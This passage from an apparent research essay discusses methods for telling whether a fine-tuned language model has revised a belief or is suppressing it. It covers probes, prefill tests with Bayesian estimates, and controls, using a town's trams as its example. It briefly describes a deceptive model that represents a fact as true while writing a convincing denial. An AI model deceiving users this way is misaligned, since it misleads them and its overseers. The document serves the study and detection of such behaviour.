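Some subjects match part of a stereotype and depart from the rest without any excuse. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who studied Spanish at school and sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but who correctly treats words such as "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to a man. Geraldine usually denies with complete sincerity that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she becomes suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. In his view, once we know all of Geraldine's dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

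In-between belief differs from low confidence. Ellen is confident of her rule in some situations and speaks as though it were false in others, which is different from being 60 per cent sure of it. A tram model that always says "possibly" would be uncertain. A model that firmly denies the trams in conversation but consistently includes them in journey plans would be a better candidate for in-between belief, as is the model that used one law of gravity in physics problems and another in a critique.

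It also differs from a researcher's own uncertainty. One reversion and one denial leave many dispositions untested, so they call for more evidence. The label is justified only when the mixed pattern is stable across many tasks and rewordings, and when excuses such as a misunderstood question can't explain it. The researcher should then report which tasks go with which claim, because the denial matters most to someone who wants to know how the model will answer users, while the trams matter more to someone who relies on its journey plans.

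Another of Schwitzgebel's examples is partial forgetting. He was gradually losing the telephone number of an old apartment. At first he could recite it easily, later he needed a prompt, and he expected that one day he would only be able to pick it out from a list. A prefilled "Yes, the tramway opened in" is a strong prompt of this kind. If the model gives the year only after such a prompt, and never uses it otherwise, the information may be fading, which is different from an intact belief that training has hidden.

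### Looking for belief inside the model

*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) criticises Schwitzgebel's account of belief and discusses his distinction between superficial and deep accounts. A superficial account, such as his own, identifies belief with a pattern in what a subject does and experiences. A deep account identifies it with whatever causes that pattern, such as a representation in the mind. On a deep account, there could therefore be a definite answer about what a subject believes even when the behaviour is mixed.

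Herrmann and Levinstein want to look inside the model because they consider its behaviour weak evidence of what it believes. A researcher can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting the person choose which one would earn them a dollar if it happened. A language model can't receive the dollar, and nobody knows whether it would care. Herrmann and Levinstein also pointed out in 2024 that language models did no long-term planning, but this reason is somewhat weaker now that models carry out practical tasks with software tools. Slocum and colleagues, for example, had models write code for a smart oven to see whether they used a false baking temperature.

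The usual instrument for looking inside is a probe, a small separate model that reads activations and tries to determine whether the language model treats a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like belief. Each is a matter of degree:

| Standard | What it requires | Tram example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer | The probe reads "The town is on a river" as true if it is |
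| Coherence | The readings fit together when statements are negated, combined or reworded | "The town had trams" and "The town never had trams" get opposite readings |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | A probe that works for rivers and arithmetic also works for transport |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write | Switching the representation from true to false removes the tram from the journey plan |

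A probe that meets only one of these standards may have found something other than belief. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, on statements without negations. Herrmann and Levinstein report that on one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once they added negated statements. Coherence alone is not enough either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a representation of what is true.

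Use is the hardest standard to check, because what a model writes depends on more than its beliefs. Accurate beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would write different things. A model could therefore represent the trams as real and use that representation to write a convincing denial.

For the tram case, a researcher could train a probe on other subjects, check it against the four standards, and then apply it to a statement about the trams with no opener. A reading of "true" would support hidden belief, and a reading of "false" would suggest that the model had stored the tram history without endorsing it. If no probe met the standards, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that attributing beliefs to the model isn't very useful.

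Leaving out the opener matters because models can learn from the text in their context, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that this may temporarily change their beliefs. After "Yes, the tramway opened in", a model might represent the tramway as real because the text implies that it is. A probe applied then would not show what the model represented before the opener.

Slocum and colleagues, drawing on work by Herrmann and Levinstein among others, included probes in their study of implanted claims. When models had learned claims from documents, their internal representations of those claims often resembled those of genuine knowledge. But claims that contradicted basic facts about the world, and claims introduced only through the prompt, remained distinguishable from genuine knowledge. This is some evidence that a model can assert a claim while representing it differently from what it learned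 in pretraining. Prefilled replies to trained denials would need separate measurements.

### How much one reversion should change the estimate

The strength of a prefill test depends on how often a model would revert if it had really revised its belief. Suppose that a researcher considers suppression and belief revision equally likely before the test. With invented figures, a leading opener produces a reversion in 90 per cent of suppressed cases and 60 per cent of revised ones. The second figure is high because a model that has revised its belief may still follow the opener or recite the old account. By Bayes' rule, the probability of suppression after a reversion is

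(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.45/0.75 = 0.60

So a result that nearly every suppressed model would produce raises the probability of suppression only from 50 to 60 per cent. Now suppose that a neutral opener produces a reversion in 70 per cent of suppressed cases and 10 per cent of revised ones. It misses more suppressed models, but a reversion is much stronger evidence:

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.35/0.40 = 0.875

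The same rule shows what to conclude if the model does not revert:

| Opener | Reversions if suppressed | Reversions if revised | Probability of suppression after a reversion | Probability of suppression after no reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Neutral | 70% | 10% | 87.5% | 25% |

With these figures, the leading opener is more informative when the model resists it. Only 10 per cent of suppressed models would resist, so resistance lowers the probability of suppression from 50 to 20 per cent. The neutral opener is better for detecting suppression, because a revised model would seldom mention the trams unprompted.

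The likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the two reversion rates, determines how far a reversion moves the estimate. It is 1.5 for the leading opener and 7 for the neutral one. The ratios for independent results multiply, so it would take five reversions after different leading openers to outweigh one after a neutral opener, since 1.5⁵ is about 7.6. Sampling five replies to the same leading opener would not be enough, because a revised model that follows a particular opener once will probably follow it again.

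The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. If the model learned its denial from thousands of detailed documents, a researcher might put the probability of suppression at 20 per cent to begin with. A reversion would then raise that estimate to 27 per cent with the leading opener and 64 per cent with the neutral one.

Researchers don't know these rates. They could estimate them from two groups of test models, one trained to hide a fact the models still use and the other trained until the new claim guides the models' answers across many tasks. The estimates would apply to another model only if its training had similar effects. The calculation also leaves out cases between suppression and complete revision, so a high figure for suppression means only that suppression fits the results better than complete revision does.

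### Controls for a sound test

Researchers should first give the same opener to the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the original model doesn't describe the trams after "Yes", the trained model's tram history isn't a return to the original model's answer. If both models give 1901 at about the same rate, training has barely changed how often that continuation appears. The comparison can't show how often the opener would produce a tram history without any knowledge of the town, so it is also worth trying the opener on similar towns that never had trams.

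Researchers should also prefill both "Yes" and "No" to see whether the model just follows whichever answer it is given. The two openers should match in length, tone and confidence. Otherwise, a difference between the continuations might reflect the kind of speaker each opener suggests, or how easily the model can detect that it didn't write the opener.

Neutral openers reduce reversions caused by the model following the text, but researchers should choose the wording before seeing results for the claim they are testing. If they try 20 openers on a revised model and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a reversion, the chance of at least one reversion is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

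Scoring should count only details that the opener did not supply. After "Yes, the town had trams", the claim that there were trams should not count, but the year and the name of the depot can. In the earlier example, a model with information about the town was 24 times as likely to give the correct year as one that was guessing. A correct year is therefore strong evidence that the information has survived, but much weaker evidence of suppression, because a model that had revised its belief could still retain the year as part of the old story.

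To separate suppression from stored information, the researcher therefore needs to check independently whether the model uses the information in other tasks. This check should take place in new conversations, so that the opener can't influence the answers, and should avoid asking about trams directly. Suppose the original model puts a tram in 80 of 100 journey plans for 1910, and a similar model that never learned about this town's trams does so in 20. If the trained model does so in 76, it is still relying on the old information, at least for planning. If it does so in 22, it has mostly stopped, even if it gives 1901 after every prefilled "Yes". A result near 50 could mean the model is uncertain every time, or that it includes trams in nearly all plans for tourists and almost none for commuters, so the researcher would need to read the individual plans.
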